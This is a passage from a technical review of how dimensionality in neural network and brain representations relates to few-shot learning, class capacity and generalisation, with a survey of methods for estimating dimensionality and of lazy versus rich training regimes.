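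In the same analysis of macaque recordings, accuracy after five examples rose from just above chance in a simulated population of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to 69% in V4, an intermediate area, and 84% in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. Dimensionality fell from V1 to V4 and then rose in IT, whereas in the networks it peaked in the layers that best match V4.

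St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, made the comparison in humans, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. Most of their results come from a network trained to predict each person's brain responses, which removes much of the variation between repeated viewings and supplies responses to images the participants never saw. The measured responses gave the same overall pattern, with lower signal-to-noise ratios.

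Because the few-shot formula predicted the errors accurately, St-Yves and colleagues could use it to examine which term accounted for differences between brain areas. In the brain, areas with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have larger distances between class centres (a correlation of 0.48) and lower dimensionality (−0.25). In the first half of the layers of two image networks, dimensionality was higher where the ratio was higher (0.40), and distance was unrelated to it (0.08). In the last layers, distances grew and dimensionality fell, matching the pattern in the brain.

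Distance and dimensionality also traded off against each other, with a correlation of −0.86 between their averages across brain areas and network layers. In the human visual system, accuracy improved mostly between the image and the earliest visual areas. In the higher areas, distance and dimensionality varied considerably, but they offset each other and accuracy hardly changed. Two areas can therefore differ greatly in dimensionality with almost no effect on how well a readout learns from them.

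St-Yves and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that brains may rely on distance because their activity varies from one presentation to the next, and high-dimensional codes can amplify such variation. Artificial networks usually have no such noise. St-Yves and colleagues also found no late rise in dimensionality like the one in monkeys. The species, the choice of areas or the recording method could explain the difference. Each fMRI measurement pools many neurons and so probably underestimates dimensionality.

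Higher dimensionality did not guarantee good generalisation in a study of abstract rules either. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) trained four types of network to recognise 35 rules governing rows of shapes, such as "same shape throughout". The networks then saw one row that followed a new rule and had to pick which of two other rows also followed it. The one-example version of the formula predicted the errors closely. In three of the networks, arithmetic rules were the hardest to generalise and had the smallest distances between rule centres, despite their relatively high dimensionality. The most accurate network gained mainly from larger distances, while its dimensionality fell.

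### How many classes a layer can separate

The opposite preference, for low within-class dimensionality, comes from a theory that SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky published in 2018 about a different problem. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reviews this theory. In this problem, a layer of N units represents P classes, and each class is randomly assigned to one of two sides. A linear readout succeeds only if it puts every pattern of every class on the correct side. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a successful readout usually exists.

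If each class is a single point, the capacity is two classes per unit, as in Cover's theorem. For classes with a substantial spread in many dimensions, it is approximately

capacity = (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is the radius of a class relative to the distance between class centres, and D is the dimensionality of the class. The theory calculates both from anchor points, the patterns that determine the position of the boundary, rather than from all patterns equally.

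A linear readout from 1,000 units can separate about 50 classes with radius R = 1 and dimension D = 40. Halving D doubles this to 100, and halving R instead raises it to about 125. The effect of D is clearest when the classes are very wide, because the boundary then has to run parallel to every direction in which any class varies, and each such direction uses up one of the readout's weights. With 40 directions per class, 1,000 weights are then enough for only 25 classes.

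In 2020, Uri Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to image-recognition networks. Capacity rose through the layers of trained networks as the radius and dimensionality of the classes fell, and the changes were steepest in the last layers.

Capacity by itself does not measure accuracy on new images, but the theory also gives the readout's margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest class. Li and colleagues use this as a proxy for accuracy. With α = P/N, the margin is approximately

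√((1 + R²)/α) − R√D

For 20 classes in 1,000 units and R = 1, the margin is 3.7 with 40 dimensions and 5.5 with 20. This supports the common claim about low dimensionality in the specific sense that compact, low-dimensional classes leave a larger margin for new images of the classes the network was trained on.

The few-shot result is consistent with this because the two theories concern different sources of error. In the capacity problem, the readout can use the full extent of every class but must satisfy many classes at once, including the members hardest to classify. Each extra dimension adds a constraint. In the few-shot problem, there are only two classes, and the readout must classify typical members correctly using a few examples, without access to the true class centres. Extra dimensions make the distances to those examples more reliable. Raising the dimensionality of a class from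 10 to 100 at a fixed radius cuts the one-example error from 21% to 0.6% in the simplest case, but also cuts the capacity by a factor of ten.

### Compressing the old classes and learning new ones

Training a network to sort a fixed set of classes can favour compressing them, which could make the network worse at representing new ones. Chou and colleagues tested this with measures from Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE), a 2025 extension of capacity theory.

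GLUE asks how many dimensions a representation needs to keep its classes separable. Starting from the full activity, it projects the patterns at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The smallest number at which a linear readout can still separate the classes at least half of the time is

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here D and R are again the dimensionality and radius of the classes, calculated from anchor points, and the capacity is P/N_crit. The new quantity Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. Shrinking each class to a point would make D zero and, without Ψ, the capacity infinite. Points still have a capacity of only two per unit, so the last stages of compression add little capacity and Ψ falls towards zero.

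Chou and colleagues trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the optimiser. All the networks reached 88 to 95% accuracy on new images of these classes. They then froze each network and trained a new linear readout on photographs from other classes. The networks that had compressed the original classes most, with low dimensionality and low utility, did worst on the new classes. This held across designs, optimisers and datasets. Accuracy on the original classes predicted performance on the new ones only weakly and inconsistently.

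Chou and colleagues then tested publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each design came in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. They compared the two versions on nine other image collections, using only the designs for which dimensionality and utility favoured the same version. That version did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37%. In one design, the newer version was 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, but its accuracy on aircraft images was 23%, compared with 40% for the older version.

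The rule has exceptions. The older version of the largest vision transformer tested had higher dimensionality, but the newer version did better on seven of the nine collections and tied on another. Untrained networks also have very high-dimensional classes and generalise poorly, so the comparison makes sense only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well. The evidence is correlational, because no experiment in the study changed dimensionality directly and measured the effect on new classes.

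The measures also failed to predict accuracy on the original images with added noise or altered brightness. Ordinary accuracy on the original classes was the best predictor in those tests. Less compressed classes therefore help with learning new categories, but do not in general protect against changes in the input.

### Tasks that share the same underlying variables

The few-shot and capacity theories both treat variation within a class as a nuisance. But many tasks depend on the same few variables, and variation that is irrelevant to one task can determine the answer in another. An object's size, for example, doesn't matter when judging whether it is on the left or the right, but it does when judging whether it is large. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, calculated the error for tasks that share variables.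 Their formula uses the dimensionality of the whole population's activity.

In their model, d variables determine each stimulus, and the stimulus evokes a pattern of activity. A task divides the space of variables in two with a flat boundary in a random direction, as in the experiments of Johnston and Fusi. The readout learns from p labelled examples by a Hebbian rule, in which each weight changes according to the product of a unit's activity and the correct answer:

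w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_p x_p) / p

Here x is the activity pattern for an example and y is +1 or −1. If the two classes are equally common, these weights point from the average pattern of one class to that of the other, like the weights of the prototype readout. The rule needs only one pass through the examples.

For large populations whose activity and variables follow bell curves, the error averaged over all tasks is

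error = (1/π) × arctan √( π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

- D is the participation ratio of the population's activity, including its noise.
- c is the neural–latent correlation, which measures how much of the activity follows the underlying variables.
- f is the signal–signal factorisation. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the activity represents the variables along uncorrelated directions with equal variance.
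- s is the signal–noise factorisation, which grows as less of the noise falls along the directions that represent the variables.

The correlation and the dimensionality appear only in the term divided by p, so they affect the error less as the number of examples grows. The two factorisation terms do not depend on p and determine the error that remains with unlimited examples.

Wakhloo and colleagues then asked which code gives the lowest error for a given number of examples. The best code represents independent variables along perpendicular directions, whatever the number of examples. How much variance each direction should receive does depend on p. If ω is the variance of a variable in the environment, its direction in the activity should have a variance proportional to

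ω / (2pω + π × Ω)

where Ω is the sum of all the variables' variances. With few examples, the second part of the denominator dominates and each direction receives variance in proportion to ω, which keeps the minor variables small. With many examples the first part dominates and all directions receive equal variance.

A numerical case shows how much this matters. Take 20 independent variables, ten of them with variance 9 and ten with variance 1, and units without noise. Because the boundaries are random, the variables with more variance have more influence on the correct answers. The table compares a code that represents all 20 variables with equal variance, a code that represents only the ten major ones, and the best possible code:

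| Examples | All 20 variables (D = 20) | Ten major variables (D = 10) | Best code | Dimensionality of the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 31% | 30% | 13 |
| 100 | 16.3% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 5.4% | 20 |

With ten examples, dropping half of the variables reduces the error slightly, because a readout cannot learn from so little data what the minor variables contribute, and they only add noise to its weights. With 1,000 examples, dropping them increases the error by much more than it reduced it with ten, and the error of the ten-variable code cannot fall below 10%, however many examples the readout learns from.

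Compression can lower the error, even though a larger D always lowers it in the formula if nothing else changes, because D cannot change alone in a noise-free code like this one. Going from 20 variables to ten halves D but raises the correlation c from 0.05 to 0.09, so c²D, on which the error depends, rises from 0.05 to 0.081. Wakhloo and colleagues explain the apparent disagreement with Sorscher and colleagues in the same way. Both theories contain a dimensionality term that shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, but the other terms and the limits on which codes are physically possible can make a lower-dimensional code best when examples are scarce.

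In the few-shot formula, the extra dimensions spread out variation that is irrelevant to the choice between two classes, whereas in the shared-variable model they carry minor variables that the tasks use. When examples are scarce, a network can therefore gain both from using fewer variables and from spreading irrelevant variation over many directions.

In John (2026), *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, Chung explains that simple representations early on help a learner "quickly learn the important features of the world". In this theory, "quickly" means from few examples. The calculation does not include the number of weight updates to the representation or how a network would move from one optimal code to the next.

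### Tests on networks, monkeys and rats

Wakhloo and colleagues first tested the formula on simulated data. They passed 40 variables through a random network to produce scrambled inputs, trained a second network on 500 tasks at once, and measured the error of Hebbian readouts on new tasks at each layer. The formula matched the errors closely. In the trained network, each nonlinear step raised the dimensionality and lowered the correlation, and each linear step did the reverse. The two factorisation measures rose steadily until the second-to-last layer. The error hardly changed between most neighbouring linear and nonlinear steps, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed these large changes in geometry.

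A harder test used a network that locates 12 body parts of a mouse in photographs, which gives 24 coordinates with very irregular distributions. The predicted errors were slightly off in absolute terms, but they accounted for 98.8% of the differences between layers. Through the network's layers, dimensionality rose while correlation and error fell.

Wakhloo and colleagues used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while two monkeys viewed images of objects that varied in position, size and angle. The error was lower in V4 than for the raw pixels and lower still in IT, and the formula predicted it well. Dimensionality was lower in V4 than in the pixels or IT. The clearest change from V4 to IT was in the signal–noise factorisation, meaning that activity unrelated to the six variables interfered less with the directions that represent them.

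The monkey data test the error formula, but not the prediction that the best code expands with experience. To test that prediction, Wakhloo and colleagues used recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of eight rats that learned over eight sessions to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. They treated position and velocity as the underlying variables. The error of the neural readout fell along with the rats' own errors, mostly in the first four sessions.

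The dimensionality of the overall activity fell during those four sessions and then rose. The dimensionality of the part that depends on position and velocity rose throughout, which suggests that the early fall came from suppressing activity unrelated to navigation. The correlation between units and variables rose and then fell. The late trends agree with the prediction that the optimal code becomes higher-dimensional and less correlated with the variables as examples accumulate.

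The early rise in correlation does not agree with the prediction. Wakhloo and colleagues explain that the brain's code is probably far from optimal at the start of learning, so the prediction applies only once performance has levelled off. This is plausible, and they saw similar early changes in their artificial networks. But it leaves only about half of the sessions to test the prediction about correlation. The steady growth of task-related dimensionality is stronger evidence.

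The rat analyses compared sessions using 19 prefrontal or 24 hippocampal units at a time. Wakhloo and colleagues warn that dimensionality measured from such recordings may not reflect that of the whole brain region.

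## Measuring the dimensionality of a learned representation

The error formulas for few and many examples require a dimensionality, which an experimenter has to estimate. The data form a table with a row for each of P inputs and a column for each of N units, and both are usually small samples of the inputs and units of interest. Methods for estimating dimensionality from this table measure different quantities and are subject to different errors.

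We can apply all of them to one synthetic case, again using the ring of direction-tuned units. The ring has 100 units with evenly spaced preferred directions and bumps 18 degrees wide. Each unit's activity has a variance of 1 as the heading changes. Weak noise, independent across units, adds a variance of 0.01 to each unit, and strong noise adds a variance of 1, equal to that of the signal.

### Counting principal components

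The simplest method counts the principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Without noise, the ring needs 6 components for 80% of the variance, 9 for 95% and 12 for 99%. The variance falls smoothly from one component to the next, so the data provide no reason to choose one of these thresholds over the others.

Strong noise adds 1 to every eigenvalue. About 60 components are then needed to explain 80% of the ring's variance and about 90 to explain 95%, and most of these components are pure noise. With weak noise, the counts stay at 6 and 9.

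The number of inputs also limits the measured dimensionality, because P points span at most P − 1 directions. A recording of 50 headings cannot give a value above 49. Rescaling the units changes the value too. Many analyses first divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, which gives nearly silent units the same influence as very active ones.

### The participation ratio in small samples

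The participation ratio needs no threshold, but it is too low when the sample is small. The reason is easier to see from the similarities between inputs than from the eigenvalues. If x_i is the activity pattern for input i, after subtracting the means, and x_i · x_j is the sum of the products of two patterns' activities, then

participation ratio = (average of x_i · x_i)² / (average of (x_i · x_j)² over all pairs)

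Suppose the activity has a variance of 1 in each of D directions. Then x_i · x_i is about D, and the numerator is D². For two different inputs, (x_i · x_j)² averages D. For an input paired with itself, it is about D². In an unlimited population such self-pairs are a negligible share of all pairs, but in a sample they are one pair in P. The denominator is therefore about D + D²/P, and the measured ratio is

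D² / (D + D²/P) = DP / (D + P)

With D = 1,000 and P = 200 inputs, the denominator is 1,000 + 5,000, and the 5,000 comes from self-pairs. The participation ratio is therefore about 167. With 200 inputs, it cannot exceed 200, however large D is.

Sampling too few units has the same effect. Chun and colleagues show that, for large samples in which all inputs and all units have similar overall strength,

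1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/N + 1/true

A representation with a true participation ratio of 50 would thus give about 29 when measured with 200 inputs and 100 units.

Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out the terms that cause the bias by averaging only over products in which all the inputs are distinct and all the units are distinct. A small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio of two estimated quantities. In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected ratio stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of P and N. The true dimensionality of brain recordings is unknown, so they took random subsets of four datasets from mice, monkeys and humans. The corrected ratio hardly changed with subset size, whereas the ordinary ratio depended on the numbers of both inputs and units.

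The correction assumes that the inputs and units are random draws from the population of interest. If electrodes pick up mainly the most active neurons, the result describes those neurons rather than the whole population. In an artificial network, the researcher can record every unit and so needs to correct only for the sampling of inputs.

### Separating signal from trial noise

Noise raises the participation ratio. For the ring, weak noise raises it from 7.2 to 7.3 and strong noise raises it to 24. Recording more units does not remove this error. With 10,000 units and the same strong noise per unit, the ratio is nearly 29. Noise still makes up half of the total variance in the numerator, but it adds very little to the denominator because it is spread over 10,000 directions.

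Cross-validated principal component analysis uses repeated presentations to solve this problem. The study that found a 1/n spectrum in the mouse visual cortex used this method, showing each image twice. The researcher finds the principal components from the first set of responses only, then projects both sets onto them. For each component, the researcher multiplies the two projections of each image and averages the products over images. This average estimates the signal variance, because the signal is the same in both presentations, while the noise differs and its products average to roughly zero. In the ring example, the components that contain only noise get values close to zero, some slightly negative, and 9 components account for 95% of the signal variance at every noise level.

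Recording far more units helps because each of the ring's components involves many units, so its variance grows in proportion to N while the noise along any one direction stays at 1. The number of components with more signal than noise rises from 10 with 100 units to 16 with 10,000. A recording of 100 neurons can therefore miss low-variance components that a recording of 10,000 reveals.

The method can spread the variance of a weak component over several components, because those found from noisy responses do not line up exactly with the true ones. The method also treats everything that differs between presentations as noise, including activity related to running or arousal, which may matter to the animal.

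Chun and colleagues use the same idea to correct the participation ratio for noise. Besides leaving out repeated inputs and units, they multiply activities from different presentations, and two presentations are enough. With simple averaging over n presentations, the noise bias shrinks only as 1/√n. A trained artificial network normally gives the same activity each time it receives the same input, so it needs no noise correction.

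### Estimating intrinsic dimensionality from neighbours

None of these methods can detect that a single angle determines the ring's activity. Estimators of intrinsic dimensionality instead use the fact that, on a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d. This holds when r is small enough that the surface is nearly flat and the points are nearly evenly spread within that distance.

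Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimator that uses the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours. The estimate at that point is

d = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

and researchers then average over points. A large k gives steadier estimates but requires the surface to be flat and evenly filled over a larger neighbourhood.

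Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the neighbourhood to the smallest possible size. Their method, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the two nearest neighbours and their ratio μ = r₂/r₁. Given the second neighbour's distance, the first is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, x^(−d), so

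probability that μ is at most x = 1 − x^(−d)

The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with a probability of 50% in one dimension, 25% in two and 0.1% in ten. The density of the points cancels out. The logarithm of μ has a mean of 1/d, which gives the estimate

d = P / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_P)

This is the Levina–Bickel estimate with k = 2. Facco and colleagues' TwoNN method instead fits a straight line to the distribution of ln μ and discards the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can distort the slope. With 2,500 points, TwoNN gave 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions) and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. On a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional dataset, it gave 6 with all the points and 22 without the outliers.

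The estimators give values that are too low when the true dimensionality is high. Among 5,000 points spread evenly through a two-dimensional disc, the point nearest the centre is about 1.4% of the radius away from it. In a 50-dimensional ball it is about 84% of the radius away, so neighbourhoods extend close to the edge of the ball, which distorts the counts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested both estimators on 5,000 points from balls of known dimensionality and found that they increasingly underestimated it as it rose. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) treats TwoNN values above about 20 as lower bounds.

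Independent noise causes the opposite error, overestimation, because it spreads points in every direction. More data make this worse, because the nearest neighbours move closer until noise dominates the distances between them. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For a noisy two-dimensional plane, they found a plateau at 2 with about 1,000 points, while larger samples gave higher values.

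### One ring and several dimensionalities

With 1,000 random headings, TwoNN gives 1 for the noise-free ring, about 25 with weak noise and about 37 with strong noise:

| Measure | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 6 | 6 | about 60 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 9 | 9 | about 90 |
| Cross-validated components for 95% of the signal variance | 9 | 9 | 9 |
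| Participation ratio | 7.2 | 7.3 | 24 |
| Participation ratio, corrected with two presentations | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| TwoNN | 1 | about 25 | about 37 |

(The TwoNN values are for 1,000 presentations and the others for unlimited presentations.)

Weak noise makes up only 1% of the variance, so it hardly changes the variance-based measures, but it makes TwoNN useless for estimating the ring's dimensionality. Noise in 100 units adds about 2 to every squared distance, far more than the squared distance along the ring between neighbouring headings. A point's two nearest neighbours are then almost equally far away, as they would be in a space of many dimensions.

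Without noise, the ring has one underlying variable, spans about nine linear directions and has a participation ratio of about seven. The larger values apply to the noisy single-trial responses, which fill many dimensions at the distances between nearest neighbours, so 25 describes that cloud of points reasonably well.

Smaller samples do not rescue TwoNN here. With weak noise, it gives about 4 for 100 headings and 1.7 for 20, which is too few points for a reliable estimate. Using more distant neighbours works better. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, introduced a generalisation called Gride that compares the distances to any two neighbours, commonly the nth and the 2nth. Applied to the same 1,000 weakly noisy responses, it gives:

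| Neighbours compared | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | about 25 |
| 10th and 20th | about 3 |
| 50th and 100th | about 1.2 |
| 200th and 400th | about 3 |

Around the 50th neighbour, distances along the ring exceed the noise, and the ring is still almost straight over that distance. Around the 200th, neighbours are far enough along the ring that its curvature raises the estimate. A single estimate of this kind therefore means little unless it stays similar over a range of distances.

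*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages the logarithm of the logarithm of the distance ratio, so it does not require knowing the ratio's full distribution. Chun and colleagues apply their corrected participation ratio to the points inside a small ball and shrink the ball. On a simulated noisy surface, their method recovered the true local dimensionality, which TwoNN greatly overestimated. However, their method requires the distances between all pairs of points and takes longer to compute.

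### Layer profiles in vision networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet. They estimated dimensionality separately for each of seven categories, using 500 images per category, so the values describe variation within a category. In most of the networks, dimensionality rose in the early layers, peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, and then fell to roughly ten at the output. Their test indicated that the peak values are lower bounds.

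They then estimated the dimensionality of the last hidden layer using about 2,000 images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower dimensionality made fewer errors on new images (a correlation of 0.94).

In VGG-16, one of the 14 networks, the last hidden layer needed about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance, whereas TwoNN estimated a dimensionality of about 18. To check whether estimation bias caused this gap, Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial data with the same covariance but no other structure. The TwoNN estimate for these data was about a hundred times higher than for the real data, and it grew with the sample size. The real patterns therefore lie on a strongly curved surface. The number of principal components also varied across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN estimate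 was flat across layers before training.

The early rise may depend on how the inputs are scaled. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, which stretched the data along one direction. TwoNN's estimate for the input images fell from about 13 to 3, although the digits had not become simpler. A small network trained on these images showed the rise and fall, but the same design trained on the original digits did not show the rise. Brightness doesn't help identify the digit, so the early layers may raise the measured dimensionality by removing it.

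In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) measured intrinsic dimensionality at short and long distances and found an expansion followed by a compression at both. Training a network on small photographs, however, lowered the short-distance dimensionality of its final layers but raised the long-distance dimensionality of every layer.

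The relationship to accuracy is reversed when dimensionality is measured by the participation ratio. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this ratio in the last layer of 52 ImageNet networks, using 2,000 images for each, and found that networks with a higher ratio were more accurate. After controlling for the number of weights, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10.

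The two findings are compatible, because high between-class dimensionality raises the participation ratio while low within-class dimensionality lowers the TwoNN estimate. Testing whether accurate networks have both properties would require applying both measures to the same networks and images. Yadav also reports that adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy, and takes this as evidence that geometry causes performance. But noise also destroys information, so this experiment cannot show whether the change in geometry caused the drop in accuracy.

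### Layer profiles in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has one activity pattern per token. Researchers usually take the pattern for the last token, since it can draw on all the preceding text. The estimates are far smaller than the number of units:

- *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer, or 1 to 3% of the width.
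- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 units.
- *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds a peak in the middle layers of every model it tests, using samples of 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some models have another peak near the output.

Chun and colleagues found a similar shape when they measured the participation ratio in Llama 3, which has 4,096 units per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. With only about 48 of the sentences, the ordinary ratio was much too low but kept the overall shape, while the corrected ratio showed differences between layers that the ordinary one had understated.

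The choice of tokens can reverse a conclusion about dimensionality. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared passages ending in a noun with passages ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimensionality in nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample only about 43. When they used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimensionality.

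The reversal occurs because patterns for the same word in different passages form a cluster. If a sample contains m passages per word and the estimator uses the kth neighbour, all k neighbours can belong to the same cluster only when k is smaller than m. When they do, the estimate describes how one word's pattern varies with context. When k is much larger than m, the estimate describes how the patterns for different words are arranged relative to one another. With N passages and n different words, m is N/n, so the switch begins at n = N/k.

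Osman and colleagues used 10,000 passages and the 128th neighbour, so the predicted switch is at about 78 words. The original preposition sample was below this number and the noun sample was far above it, so the two estimates measured different things. The switch occurred at the predicted point in all eight models, which had between 410 million and 12 billion weights. It also occurred there with the Levina–Bickel estimator.

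Near the switch, another sharp peak appeared in the last layers, where clusters of the same word begin to overlap with others. Osman and colleagues consider this late peak an artefact. This gives reason to distrust late peaks in other studies, but the artefact may not account for all of them, because ordinary text mixes common and rare words. The peak in the middle layers appeared both above and below the switch.

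### Can a layer raise the dimensionality?

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to these profiles. Nearly all layers are Lipschitz maps, which never stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. (Standard attention layers are Lipschitz if their inputs are bounded.) Schulte and Rügamer prove that such maps cannot raise the true intrinsic dimensionality, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of vision networks and of the three language models they tested, Llama, Mistral and Pythia. They add that the true value for language models is zero, because finite texts can produce only a countable set of points. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimensionality even in relative terms.

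The proof concerns infinitely small distances, while an estimate from a sample depends on the distances between neighbouring points. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip that is 1 unit long and 0.0001 units wide. Neighbours are about 0.001 apart along the strip, so TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that widens the strip 10,000 times turns it into a square, and TwoNN then gives about 2, although the true dimensionality is 2 both before and after. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses the same kind of stretching to explain why measured dimensionality can rise with depth. The theorem therefore implies that a rising profile is not evidence of new degrees of freedom, but the profile can still show that variation too small to notice in one layer has become large in the next.

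Schulte and Rügamer found that, in the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimate. Noise had the same effect on the ring, but in the language models the growth may come from information about each passage's context. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. They recommend interpreting the profiles in those terms and reporting the entropy alongside them.

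### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Over how many linear directions does the activity spread? | Participation ratio, corrected for sampling | Randomly chosen inputs and units; two presentations if responses are noisy |
| How quickly does the variance fall beyond the leading directions? | Cross-validated principal components | Repeated presentations and many units |
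| How many variables locate a point on the surface? | TwoNN or Gride, at several distances | Little noise and a true value below about 20 |
| How many examples will a readout need for a new category? | Participation ratio within each category, with the distances between categories | Enough examples per category |
| Which rules can a readout implement? | Accuracy of readouts trained on those rules | Tests on new trials |

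Researchers who report any of these numbers should state how many inputs and units they used, how they chose them, and whether the inputs came from one category or many. They should also state whether they removed the noise, and if so using how many presentations, and how they preprocessed the activity, including whether they centred each unit's activity or divided it by its standard deviation. For language models, they should add which token they used, how many different words the sample contained, and whether they measured before or after the final normalisation step, which drastically changes the last layer's patterns.

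An estimate of dimensionality should be reported with the method's settings, such as the variance threshold or the number of neighbours compared. Repeating the estimate on half of the inputs and half of the units takes very little compute. If the result changes noticeably, it depends on the sample size.

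## Which kind of code training produces

Two networks with the same layers can learn the same task to the same accuracy using different kinds of code. One may keep a hidden layer that is a random expansion of its inputs, while the other develops a hidden layer that represents little besides a few task variables. In artificial networks, the size of the initial weights largely determines which kind of code training produces.

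### Large and small starting weights

The effect already appears in a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w, and the readout multiplies the result by a weight a, so the output is a × w × x. Suppose the task is to reproduce x, which requires aw = 1. With inputs of variance 1 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent changes the weights at each update by

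change in w = 0.01 × (1 − aw) × a

change in a = 0.01 × (1 − aw) × w

Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other weight. If a starts at zero and w starts at 3, a grows quickly and only has to reach 0.33, so w hardly changes. If w starts at 0.01 instead, both weights grow slowly at first, then faster, until each is close to 1.

| | Large start | Small start |
|---|---|---|
| Input weight w before training | 3 | 0.01 |
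| Input weight w after training | 3.02 | 1.00 |
| Readout weight a after training | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Updates until aw is within 1% of its target | about 50 | about 760 |

(For small steps, w² − a² stays constant during training, which fixes the final values.)

Researchers call training lazy when the input weights stay almost where they started, and rich when training reshapes them. In a larger network, each hidden unit also has weights on irrelevant inputs, and training does not consistently increase them. If the weights start small, those on relevant inputs grow to around 1 while the others stay near 0.01, so the hidden layer comes to represent mostly task-relevant information. If they start large, both kinds stay near 3, so the hidden layer is still the random expansion it was before training, and the readout must combine units to cancel the irrelevant signals. The neural tangent kernel,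 the fixed kernel that needed more examples than a trained network to learn XOR, describes the lazy extreme.

### Two conflicting tasks in one network

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared the two regimes on a pair of tasks that require different answers to the same image. Each image showed a blurred blob at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Two extra inputs signalled the context, which determined whether the network had to report the blob's horizontal or vertical position. The network had 100 hidden ReLU units, and its readout weights always started small. Flesch and colleagues varied the initial scale of the input weights between 0.01 and 3.0 and trained 30 networks at each scale.

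| | Scale 3.0 (lazy) | Scale 0.01 (rich) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components for 95% of the hidden layer's variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed to keep accuracy at its ceiling | 8 | 3 |
| Learning speed | up to ten times faster | slower |
| Accuracy when the test images contain noise | lower | higher |

The second row comes from deleting components from the trained hidden layer and checking whether the network still gave the right answers. It separates the regimes more clearly than the first row, because it counts only the directions the readout relies on.

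"Faster" here means fewer weight updates. The networks saw all 50 combinations of image and context in training, so the comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency or generalisation to unseen combinations. Flesch and colleagues say it is an open question how the two regimes compare in their ability to generalise.

The hidden layers of the lazy networks kept the 5-by-5 grid of positions in both contexts. Those of the rich networks compressed the grid along the direction that did not matter for each task, leaving two perpendicular strips, one per task.

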